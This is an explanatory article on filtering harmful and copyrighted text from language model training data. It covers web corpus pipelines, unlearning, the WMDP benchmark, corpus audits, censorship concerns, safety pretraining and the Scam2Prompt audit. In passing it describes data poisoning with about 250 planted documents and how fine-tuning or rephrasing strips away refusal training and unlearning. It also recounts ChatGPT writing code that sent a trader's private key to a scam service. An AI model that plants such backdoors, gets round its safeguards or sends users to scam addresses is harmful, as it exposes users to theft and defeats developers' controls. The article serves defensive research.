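# Harmful and copyrighted text in language model training data, and the filters used against it

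## How web text reaches a model's outputs, and where filters act

Training data filtering removes unwanted text from the documents a language model learns from. A language model is a program that writes by predicting text piece by piece. It learns to do this from a corpus, a collection of documents so large that most of it has to come from the public web. The web contains pirated novels, scam pages, descriptions of software flaws and biology that can be used in weapons, and some of this material appears in what models write. Other unwanted content includes personal data and, in image models, sexual abuse imagery.

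Developers can act against harmful or copyrighted text at several points between the web page and the model's output. Which points are effective depends on the kind of text and on whether the developer keeps the finished model on its own machines.

### From crawl to corpus

Most corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that automated programs collect by following links. Many developers don't publish the steps that come next, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a count for almost every stage in making the corpus for the model of the same name.

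They took 104 of Common Crawl's periodic snapshots, running through the end of 2024. Software first extracted the text from each page, removing menus and formatting code. Rules that needed little computation then dropped pages whose addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated lines, and pages without English text. Next, they removed copies, a step called deduplication, in three passes.

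| Stage of the Olmo 3 web corpus | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages from the crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After the blocklist, the rules and the language check | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of passages repeated across pages | 9.7 billion |

The last filter was a quality classifier, a small model that scores how likely a text is to be of a given kind. The team trained it to give higher scores to text resembling chatbot conversations or the plain explanations on a Reddit forum than to ordinary web pages. They then sampled the best-scoring pages more than once, up to seven times. The final mix held about 6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 76% of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic PDFs and code.

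Very little of this concerns harm. The rules and the classifier measure how well a page reads, so a clear virology paper or a pirated novel on an unremarkable site would probably pass every stage, and might score well. Other pipelines are similar. *CuraWeb* (2026) started with 184.9 billion documents. Removing exact copies left 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of spam and adult addresses then removed only about one in eighteen of those. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, went further by blocking known malicious sites and adding a classifier for sensitive content.

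Developers deduplicate text mainly to save computing, but deduplication also bears on copyright. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of openly licensed text, notes when explaining its own deduplication that models are more likely to memorise repeated text. Sampling the best pages several times reintroduces some of the repetition.

### What training does with a page

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this forecast with the token that really follows and computes a penalty:

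loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

If the model gave the true token a probability of 1%, the penalty is about 4.6; at 50% it is about 0.7. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty. The penalty does not depend on what the text says, so a correct guess at the next word of a novel counts as much as a correct guess at the next character of a phishing link.

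The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, turns it into an assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers usually show the model examples of good answers, then reward outputs that human raters prefer. At deployment, they put the model inside a larger system with a chat window, web search and often a separate filter on inputs and outputs.

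Training the base model takes much longer than the later stages. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for the base model and about 9 for everything after it. A developer who discovers an unwanted subject in the corpus after training has to train the base model again or try to repair the finished model.

### Repetition, fact and skill

A training document can affect a model's outputs in three ways. The model may repeat the document word for word, or it may restate a fact from it in different words. The document may also be one of thousands that together give the model a skill, such as spotting errors in code, without any one of them being recognisable in the outputs.

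A copied novel is the clearest example of a model repeating text word for word, because copyright mainly protects the wording and a popular book appears on the web in many copies. Researchers test for memorisation by giving a model a passage and checking whether it continues as the original does. A model must also reproduce a scam address exactly for the link to work, but a few dozen characters are enough to cause harm.

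Memorising text doesn't guarantee that a model can use the facts in it. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports experiments on invented biographies in which a model could memorise every sentence and still be unable to answer a question about a person's birthplace. Models tended to succeed when the corpus presented the same facts in varied forms ("knowledge augmentation"). A model is therefore more likely to be able to answer questions about a subject if many pages cover it in different words than if one page is copied many times.

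Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put numbers on this. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the answers automatically against bibliographic databases. For 16 of the models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters (another word for weights), they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ a curve that squeezes the result between 0 and 1. Size and topic frequency alone explained 60% of the variation. On this formula, thinning out a subject lowers recall by degrees, with no sudden point at which the knowledge vanishes, and a larger model recalls more from the same supply. S is only a stand-in for what the corpora held, and references are an easy kind of fact to check, so the formula is better evidence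 for the direction of the effect than for its size in, say, virology.

The best evidence for skills comes from school mathematics. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how far each of 5 million documents from the training corpus of two models had raised or lowered the probability of a given answer. (An exact figure would require retraining the model without the document.) For 40 factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For 40 reasoning questions, on arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, the answer almost never appeared among the most influential documents, even when the sample contained it. The influential documents for these questions showed a method, in formulas or code, and a document that helped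 with one slope problem tended to help with others.

Nobody has shown that exploit writing or laboratory troubleshooting works the same way. If it does, deleting the pages that state a dangerous conclusion will leave a model's ability to reach it largely intact, so a filter has to remove text from across the subject. This fits Bengio and colleagues' observation that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

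Descriptions of software flaws can supply a model with facts and also build its skill. A model can recall a disclosed flaw (an n-day) as a fact, but a flaw still unknown to the software's maker (a zero-day) usually isn't described on any web page, so finding one takes skill. In biology, a paper mainly supplies facts, while many papers on laboratory methods may supply something closer to competence.

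### Filtering before training

Choosing which sources to include is the bluntest measure. A developer who uses only openly licensed books needs no filter for pirated ones, provided the licences are genuine. Developers of biological models also select sources this way. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus.

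Within the chosen sources, a blocklist flags any document that contains a listed word or comes from a listed address. Looking up strings takes almost no computation, but it ignores context, so a listed word like "pathogen" can flag a harmless hospital leaflet. A classifier takes the surrounding text into account but needs more computation. In one version of their filter in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the classifier only on documents in which the blocklist had found at least two suspect terms.

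A classifier gives each document a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the filter flags a document for removal. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also more harmless text. Two measures describe the result: precision, the share of flagged documents that are unwanted, and recall, the share of unwanted documents that are flagged.

Both can mislead when the unwanted text is rare. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest.

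- It removes 950 of the 1,000 harmful documents and misses 50.
- It also removes 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990.
- Its precision is 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990), or about 9%.

Although the filter's error rates look acceptable, ten of every eleven documents it discards are harmless. To reach a precision of one half at the same recall, it could wrongly flag only about one in a thousand harmless documents.

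Whether 9% is a bad result depends on what the 9,990 false alarms are. Losing a random 1% of a corpus would hardly be noticeable, but false alarms tend to be legitimate text on subjects close to the filter's target. An ordinary genetics lecture resembles dangerous biology far more than a recipe does, and a security advisory resembles an attack. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this loss and deliberately filtered too much because they were more concerned about missing unwanted text.

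At the rates in the example, a filter would also miss 485,000 harmful documents in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, which has 9.7 billion web documents. If a model needs many pages to learn a subject, it may not learn much from the 5% of harmful pages that remain. But a few remaining pages could be enough for it to learn a scam address.

### Acting on the model

Developers can also intervene in pretraining itself. In *DETER* (2026), researchers filtered the documents and also suppressed the model's learning of the target subject during training. At every model size they tried, this more than doubled the model's resistance to later fine-tuning on that subject, compared with filtering alone.

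Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the developer gathers one set of hazardous texts and one of harmless texts. Further training then scrambles the model's internal activity on the hazardous texts while keeping it steady on the harmless ones. This takes far less compute than a new pretraining run, and the developer doesn't need to find every relevant page in the original corpus. However, scrambling may only block access to knowledge that is still in the weights. Bengio and colleagues judge that current unlearning methods can be fragile and can damage other abilities.

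Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Most chatbots have had this training. Users still sometimes get around it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into parts.

The last measure is to check inputs and outputs. Separate classifiers examine the user's message and the model's reply, and can block either. Of these measures, this is the only one a developer can change within hours without changing the model. It is also well suited to stopping word-for-word repetition, because software can compare a reply with a known text. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that they require extra computing and are somewhat vulnerable to attack.

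### Open and closed weights

A model has closed weights when the developer keeps them on its own servers and users can only send and receive text. It has open weights when anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and alter it. Some companies offer something in between, such as letting customers fine-tune a model whose weights they never see. As of early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. They also point out that a release cannot be undone, since copies remain wherever people have stored them.

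The measures above differ in how well they hold up once a model's weights are released. Input and output checks are separate programs, so whoever runs the downloaded model can leave them off. Refusal training is part of the weights, but a modest amount of fine-tuning removes it, and even harmless fine-tuning can wear it away. Unlearning has held up little better. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier tests and found that several hundred further training steps (updates of the weights) or fewer consistently undid the existing techniques.

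Giving a model a capability it never learned is harder than undoing a safeguard added later, because it requires supplying the missing text and training the model on it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites two studies in which this took orders of magnitude more computing. That is the main argument for filtering data before training open models. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges it, attributing the resistance that O'Brien's team measured to the model's particular numerical form and reporting that the same resistance can be reproduced in an unfiltered model with little computing. If that holds up, the need for a long, compute-heavy fine-tuning run is weak evidence that the knowledge was absent.

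Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a dangerous text that someone gives it. With open weights, nothing outside the model can prevent this. O'Brien and colleagues remark that with closed weights it can even be an advantage, because a company could filter its model, keep the sensitive literature in a separate database, and give only trusted users access to the database. Li's team similarly proposed giving the public an unlearned model and approved researchers the full one. Both schemes depend on the developer keeping control of access.

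### WMDP, the usual test

To find out whether a filter or an unlearning method has worked, researchers need to measure what a model knows about weapons without publishing instructions for making them. Most use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so blind guessing scores 25%. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, lists 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

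The WMDP questions ask about the precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, and about closely related topics, rather than the dangerous knowledge itself, on the reasoning that a model ignorant of these will probably be ignorant of the rest. A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge it would need to help with an attack, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. In biology, the test mostly measures recall of facts rather than laboratory skill. A model can also guess the answers to some questions from the wording of the options. Researchers usually report WMDP scores next to scores on MMLU, a general test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects from law to medicine, because a filter that lowered both would have removed much more than weapons knowledge.

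## Harmful pages in Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb

Earlier audits of harmful text in training corpora mostly searched for suspect words. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model to judge whole pages. The Microsoft team sampled a million pages from each of three sources: Common Crawl; C4, an early cleaned corpus that Google researchers made from it; and FineWeb, a larger one that the company Hugging Face released in 2024.

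### One subject, two kinds of page

Mendu and colleagues sorted harmful text into five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm (which includes misinformation and political radicalisation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. In each category, they called a page toxic if it promoted the harm or explained how to do it, and topical if it only discussed the subject. They called all other pages safe.

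Single words aren't enough to label a page correctly. A medical article on suicide prevention and a page that romanticises suicide both contain the word "self-harm", so a blocklist would flag both. The pages differ in what they encourage, which only becomes clear over several sentences.

The scheme works less well for technical subjects. It counts tutorials on ethical hacking (breaking into a system with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses) as topical because their purpose is legitimate, but someone without permission can follow the same tutorials. Sober, accurate technical writing may be more useful to an attacker than a page full of threats, and a label based on intent doesn't capture this. None of the five categories covers weapons-related biology or copyrighted text, so the audit doesn't show how common either is.

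### What the audit found

| Share of pages, toxic / topical | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% / 1.2% | 0.3% / 2.8% | 0.3% / 3.5% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% / 0.7% | 0.5% / 1.6% | 0.6% / 2.1% |
| Sexual content | 2.2% / 0.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.9% / 1.4% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% / 0.6% | 0.7% / 1.2% | 0.9% / 2.4% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% / 0.4% | 0.4% / 0.7% | 1.6% / 1.3% |
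| Any category | 4.1% / 3.4% | 2.1% / 6.8% | 3.9% / 10.6% |

A page can belong to several categories, so the bottom row is sometimes lower than the sum of the others. At FineWeb's rate, a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would contain about 380 million toxic pages.

C4 and FineWeb have much less toxic sexual content than Common Crawl, which Mendu and colleagues attribute to keyword filters. Toxic pages about illegal activities are about as common in both as in the raw crawl. Hacking accounts for a third of these pages and smuggling for almost half. In FineWeb, the share of toxic pages on self-inflicted harm, mostly about extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts, is nearly twice that of Common Crawl. Cleaning can raise this share without adding any such pages, because quality filters remove many shopping sites, and articles about health, law and society, including toxic ones, then make up more of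 what is left. The same effect probably explains why FineWeb has three times Common Crawl's share of topical pages.

All these shares depend on how well the model labelled the pages. To check this, two specialists independently labelled 491 pages, chosen to cover every category. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The team then tuned a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which reached a precision of 87% and a recall of 79% on toxic pages. It missed 43% of the pages with toxic ideological content. With the same prompt, recall fell to 55% for Google's Gemini 2 Flash and to 3% for a small version of the Chinese model R1. About a third of the test pages were toxic, compared with 2% to 4% of the audited pages, so false alarms probably make up a larger share of the pages labelled toxic in the audit than in the test.

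GPT-4o would be expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the team used its labels to train HarmFormer, a classifier with only 149 million parameters. HarmFormer reached a precision of 88% and a recall of 81%, but the test labels also came from GPT-4o, so these figures measure how well it imitates GPT-4o and are weak evidence of how often a person would agree. Recall was 88% for sexual content and 44% for hate and violence. Most false alarms were pages that report a hateful act or remark without endorsing it. On a separate OpenAI test of 1,680 short texts, HarmFormer's precision was 64%, so more than a third of what it flagged was harmless. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google, had a precision of 82% on the same test but caught only 55% of the toxic texts, while HarmFormer caught 84%.

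Mendu and colleagues also had six base models continue 10,376 snippets of such pages, each cut off where a toxic continuation seemed most likely. GPT-4o judged each opening and continuation together and labelled about 27% of them toxic. The figure was 76% when the opening was already toxic and about 10% when it was safe. The 76% is hard to interpret because a toxic opening could be enough for the label. The team didn't train a model on a cleaned corpus, so the test can't show how much filtering would have helped.

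Mendu's audit covered only English. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 11 open Chinese corpora in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*. They extracted the most frequent strings from a small sample of each corpus, searched the web for each string, and had a model classify it from the results. Pornography, gambling, gaming, video-site spam and meaningless fragments made up between 0.5% and 83% of the tokens they counted, depending on the corpus. In the Chinese part of Common Crawl, the share was 35% in the 2024 snapshot and 80% in the 2026 one. They counted only tokens of at least three Chinese characters, which leaves out most ordinary words, so these percentages overstate the share of all text and can't be compared with Mendu's.

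Many of the unwanted tokens look innocent. "Old driver" is slang for someone who shares pornography, and "Venetian", the name of a casino resort, often indicates gambling spam. More than 96% of the unwanted tokens appeared in only one of the 11 corpora, so a blocklist compiled from one corpus would miss most of those in another.

### Seven filters on the same text

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) compares seven filters on the same English pages from Common Crawl, in five samples of about 103,000 documents each. Two are word lists: the blocklist used to build C4, and a version of Hatebase, a collection of hate terms. Three are toxicity classifiers: Perspective, profanity-check, and a FastText model that the Allen Institute for AI used on an earlier corpus. The last two are quality classifiers, which keep pages that resemble either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a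 collection of pages recommended by Reddit users.

The filters gave very different results. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and FastText 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 36% of those that FastText flagged. The word lists also matched different kinds of words. The most common matches for the C4 blocklist were sexual words, while those for Hatebase included "slave" and "married to", which appear in many histories and biographies.

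The quality classifiers did worst at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia version deleted 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. The OpenWebText version deleted 45% of all sentences and 31% of the harmful ones. Both removed a smaller share of the harmful text than random deletion would have, so a developer who relies on a quality filter for safety may end up with a corpus in which harmful text is slightly more common than before.

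Stranisci and Hardmeier then examined whom the deleted text was about. They matched names in the samples to a database of 10.8 million people and grouped the mentions by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. The post-colonial group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
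|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| FastText | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Wikipedia quality | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| OpenWebText quality | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

With every word list and toxicity classifier, one of the two groups of women lost the largest share of its mentions. Profanity-check removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as those of Western men. Some of these removals were intended, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed was pornographic actor. But the filters still left fewer mentions of women in the corpus, and women made up only about a fifth of mentions before filtering. The quality classifiers had the opposite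 effect and removed more mentions of men.

This method covers only text about people well known enough to be in the database. It doesn't cover text written by members of a group, which filters can also remove. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training corpora, cites earlier research showing that the C4 blocklist disproportionately removes text in that variety of English.

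### The censorship objection

Changing the word list or the classifier's training examples can turn a hate speech filter into a filter for dissent. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods for making models safe are dual-use for this reason, and that filtering before training changes a model most deeply. A refusal shows the user that a subject is off limits, but if the developer has removed the subject from the training data, the model may give no sign that anything is missing. O'Brien and colleagues value filtering because the removed knowledge is hard to put back, which would also make it useful to a government that wanted a massacre forgotten. Better classifiers make the problem worse because they can recognise a viewpoint, while a word list finds only names and phrases.

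Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that Chinese AI companies start by filtering out politically "problematic" information and compiling lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper has built a training corpus of what it calls mainstream values. Western models also withhold more when users write in Simplified Chinese, even though their developers have no wish to censor, because the Chinese text available for training has already passed through state control.

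The Microsoft audit shows how easily a safety filter can extend to political speech. One of its examples of toxic ideological content is a Reddit thread with an abusive question about conservatives. The thread is crude, but it is political speech. Ideological harm is also among the categories where the filters made the most mistakes.

Developers who filter can reply that the objection applies mainly to broad targets. Filtering out technical text about biological weapons removes very little that citizens need for political debate. If the developer publishes the filter's criteria, outsiders can check whether it keeps to that subject. The developer can also measure what else the filter removes, as Stranisci and Hardmeier did for mentions of women, and test the finished model on related subjects. A filter for "misinformation" is much harder to defend this way because people disagree about what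 counts as misinformation.

Many developers have not met these conditions. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that newer ones tend to describe filtering only in general terms. The reports for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and several other models didn't mention any filtering of harmful text. Publication also doesn't stop a state that censors openly. Ball and Hackemann accept that safety research should continue, and ask for outside audits, tests for suppressed information and a choice of competing models. They also note that filtering before training is the most expensive form of control, while a hidden instruction to a finished model costs almost nothing. A censor therefore has easier tools than filtering, though none of them changes a model as thoroughly.

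### Rewriting unsafe text

Deletion is not the only option. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, kept the subjects of unsafe pages and changed how the corpus presents them. Their method has four steps:

1. **Scoring.** Two classifiers rate each page from 0 (safe) to 5, and the higher score counts.
2. **Rewriting.** A language model turns pages with scores of 1 to 3 into lessons, podcasts and other formats that explain the risks.
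3. **Refusals.** Pages with scores of 4 or 5 become conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and then articles on why the request was wrong.
4. **Tagging.** A special warning token, inserted throughout unsafe text, teaches the model to associate the token with harm. When the model later writes an answer, the software discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token.

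One model that the team tried wrongly gave a score of 4 to a student's article about motorised sunglasses. Its stated reasons were self-harm and radiation exposure, because the article jokingly described the sun as a ball of fire. The team chose a different model but still preferred a strict filter that flags some safe pages.

Rewriting also changes what a model can learn from a page. In one example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. The excerpt in the paper explains why lynching was wrong but no longer mentions the town or the year. Ball and Hackemann distinguish censorship from manipulation, which distorts what users believe without their noticing. Rewriting avoids the gaps that deletion leaves, but it lets the developer influence how the model learns history, so published criteria are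 at least as necessary as they are for deletion.

Maini and colleagues tested the method on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics.

| Training data | Harmful requests the model went along with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
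| With refusal conversations added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With tags and the check during writing | 8.4% |

Deleting every unsafe page made the model slightly more compliant with harmful requests than leaving the corpus alone. Maini and colleagues think the model had never learned to recognise such requests, a question that also arises with token-level filters. The test measures willingness, and a model can agree to a harmful request without knowing anything useful about it, so the result doesn't contradict the case for removing weapons knowledge.

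After ordinary safety training, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests, so the benefit is that this behaviour lasts better through the later mathematics training. Adding the warning tags only during fine-tuning still left compliance at about 30% after the mathematics training. The tags help most when the software checks for them as the model writes. Users of open-weight models can turn that check off, so the 20.0% rate without it is more relevant to those models.

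Average scores on nine standard tests of general ability barely changed, staying between 42.7% and 43.5%. But models this small scored only 27% to 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so a loss of advanced knowledge could hardly have lowered their MMLU scores.

Much of the same team then varied when the rewritten and refusal data enter training, in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained models on safe pages alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of 600 billion tokens. Under ordinary text generation, the base models trained only on safe pages were again the least safe, and those given the other data after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. With the check for warning tags on, adding the data from the first token worked best. The models trained only on safe pages also answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly,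 against 12.7% for those given the rewritten data from the start.

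## Scam addresses in AI-written code

In November 2024 a cryptocurrency trader lost about $2,500 after running a script that ChatGPT had written for him to buy a digital token. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) retraces the conversation, which the trader later published. ChatGPT's first two scripts were harmless. The trader then said the script had to buy through a particular trading platform, which was legitimate and popular but had no official interface for programs. ChatGPT's next script sent the order to an outside service, along with the wallet's private key, which gives anyone who holds it full control of the money. The script failed at first, so the trader went back to ChatGPT several times to fix the errors, and his wallet was empty within 30 minutes of a successful run.

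Thieves ran the service and had spread documentation for it over GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman, where programmers share code and instructions. The documentation's wording closely matched the trader's request. Honest services for the same platform existed but took more programming to use. They never ask for a private key, because the user's own computer can sign each order and send only the signature. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the theft, GitHub quickly removed the fraudulent code after the trader reported it. In August 2025, Chen's team found the service still running at a slightly different address.

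### From planted pages to a model's answer

Documentation like this could get through a pipeline such as the one for Olmo 3. The pages were on reputable sites that its blocklist wouldn't flag, and its quality classifier favours plain explanations like those in good documentation. Thieves who describe the same service in different words on four sites would also get most of their pages past deduplication. They may not need many pages, since Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

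In this theft, ChatGPT probably got the scam address from a live web search, not from its training data. The trader's screenshot shows a list of sources, as an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* points out. The address was also only two months old at the time of the theft. Until an update in January 2025, the training data for ChatGPT's GPT-4o model ended in November 2023, according to OpenAI's release notes as quoted in Zenken's *ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff Has Moved to June 2024* (2025), a company blog post. If the trader was using GPT-4o, its training data ended about ten months before the address existed.

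The theft is a better example of planted pages appearing in search results than of a model absorbing scam content in training, although Chen and colleagues present it as the latter. The evidence for absorption has to come from their audit, in which the models had no web search.

### The Scam2Prompt audit

The audit started from two public lists of scam sites, which browser plug-ins use to warn their users. Together they held about 307,000 addresses, of which 28,570 still led to a readable page. Language models read these pages and wrote short programming requests that each page might be relevant to. Four models then answered about 265,000 such requests: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Llama 4 Scout from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Software extracted every web address from the resulting programs and checked it with three independent detectors of malicious sites.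 A program counted as malicious if any detector flagged an address in it.

On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which answered them. Generating text more randomly hardly changed the result.

All four models produced a malicious program for 3,150 of the requests. Of these requests, 1,991 contained a known scam address. Chen and colleagues kept a random 400 of those 1,991 and all 1,159 of the others, then discarded 182 that didn't call for code. They used the remaining 1,377 as a benchmark to test seven newer models, all from 2025. About half of the benchmark requests concern cryptocurrency, and the rest cover subjects such as online shopping, travel and finance.

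| Model | Malicious programs, all 1,377 requests | Requests blocked by the model's filter | Malicious programs, 637 requests that all seven completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 553 | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 24 | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 115 | 41.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 18 | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 1 | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 3 | 47.6% |
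| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 12 | 49.1% |

These rates are much higher than 4.24% because the team chose only requests that four models had already failed. The 4.24% figure doesn't measure the everyday rate either, since every request in the audit started from a scam page. Measuring that rate would require running the detectors over code that models had written for a sample of ordinary users.

It is also hard to tell whether the newer models had improved. The four original models scored 100% on the benchmark because it was built from requests on which they had failed, but when the team ran GPT-4o on it again two months later, the rate was only 50%. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model in between. Part of the fall could also come from how the requests were selected, because if a model's answers vary from one run to the next, some of its original failures will have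 happened by chance. Four of the seven newer models scored between 43% and 47%, not far below GPT-4o's second result.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best mainly because its filter blocked 40% of the requests. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, its lead over GPT-5 was small enough to be due to chance. The age of the training data doesn't explain the ranking, since Gemini 2.5 Flash has the same training cutoff as Gemini 2.5 Pro but more than three times its rate.

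Two common safeguards did little. An input and output filter from the chip company NVIDIA flagged none of the requests and only 8 of the 3,441 malicious programs. This is unsurprising, because a program that contacts a scam site can be tidy, working code with nothing in it to show who owns the site. The team also gave GPT-4o web search and told it to check its addresses, which lowered its rate from 50% to 29%. In many of the remaining cases, the search found nothing that clearly identified the site as a scam, or the model used the address anyway.

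The models also wrote malicious addresses that were on neither list. The team reported these to MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet that maintains one of the lists. MetaMask confirmed that 62 of the sites were malicious and added them to its list.

### Memory or guesswork

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam content has contaminated training data on a large scale. They didn't have access to any of the corpora, so they inferred this from what the models wrote.

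The best argument that these addresses came from training data is the overlap between models. Each model wrote 3,400 to 3,700 malicious domains (a domain is the part of an address that identifies the site), and 2,029 of them appeared in the output of all four. Three companies had collected the training data separately, but from the same public web. If the models had been making addresses up, the overlap should have been much smaller. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, looked at domains that four older models had used in code and that turned out to be invented or lapsed. On average, the models shared less than 1% of these.

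However, the models in the audit all answered the same requests, and many of those requests contained a scam address or enough information to guess one. Of the 3,150 requests that led all four models to include a scam address in their code, nearly two thirds named one, as do 342 of the 1,377 requests in the benchmark. Others name the service, which is often enough to guess the address. Every sample request in the conference slides by Chen and colleagues names the service. In the worked example in their paper, the brand name of a bitcoin service is itself a web address, and several models put the usual prefix for a programming interface in front of it. Grok Code Fast 1 added a comment that the address was assumed and that the user should verify it.

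Li and Gao found similar copying when models invented the names of packages, the ready-made code that programmers install. Between 5% and 11% of the invented names were words taken directly from the request.

The full addresses also suggest guesswork. Each model wrote between 6,700 and 8,500 different malicious addresses, but only 1,119 were common to all four, so the models matched on the site far more often than on the rest of the address. This would tend to happen if they worked from the service's name and made up the rest. If they had memorised the documentation, they should have reproduced the whole address.

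A smaller test with three sizes of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, provides some evidence for memory. When the request named a scam address, all three models had a rate of about 46%. When it didn't, the rate was 31% for the 4-billion-parameter model and about 40% for the 12-billion and 27-billion models. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smallest model's rate was lower because it more often fails to finish a difficult program, but that should have lowered its rate on both kinds of request. Larger models remember more, so memory is a plausible explanation for the gap, though it doesn't explain why the rate stopped rising at 12 billion parameters.

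The audit therefore shows that models write scam addresses, but not how many of those addresses they learned in training. This affects how serious the result is, because a user who asks for code to work with a scam service by name has already been deceived, and the model only fails to warn them. The trader, by contrast, named a legitimate platform, and ChatGPT directed him to a scam address. Scam addresses written in response to requests like his would be much better evidence of memorization, because guessing from the platform's name would produce the platform's own address. The benchmark separates requests that name a scam address from those that don't, but it doesn't separate requests that name a scam service from those that name a legitimate one.

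The 62 new sites raise the same problem. Chen and colleagues conclude that the sites had probably escaped detection for more than a year, because the four models' training data ended by August 2024. This assumes that the models had learned the addresses from that data. If a model made up an address, a scammer could have registered it later. Li and Gao warn that attackers can look for invented domains and register them.

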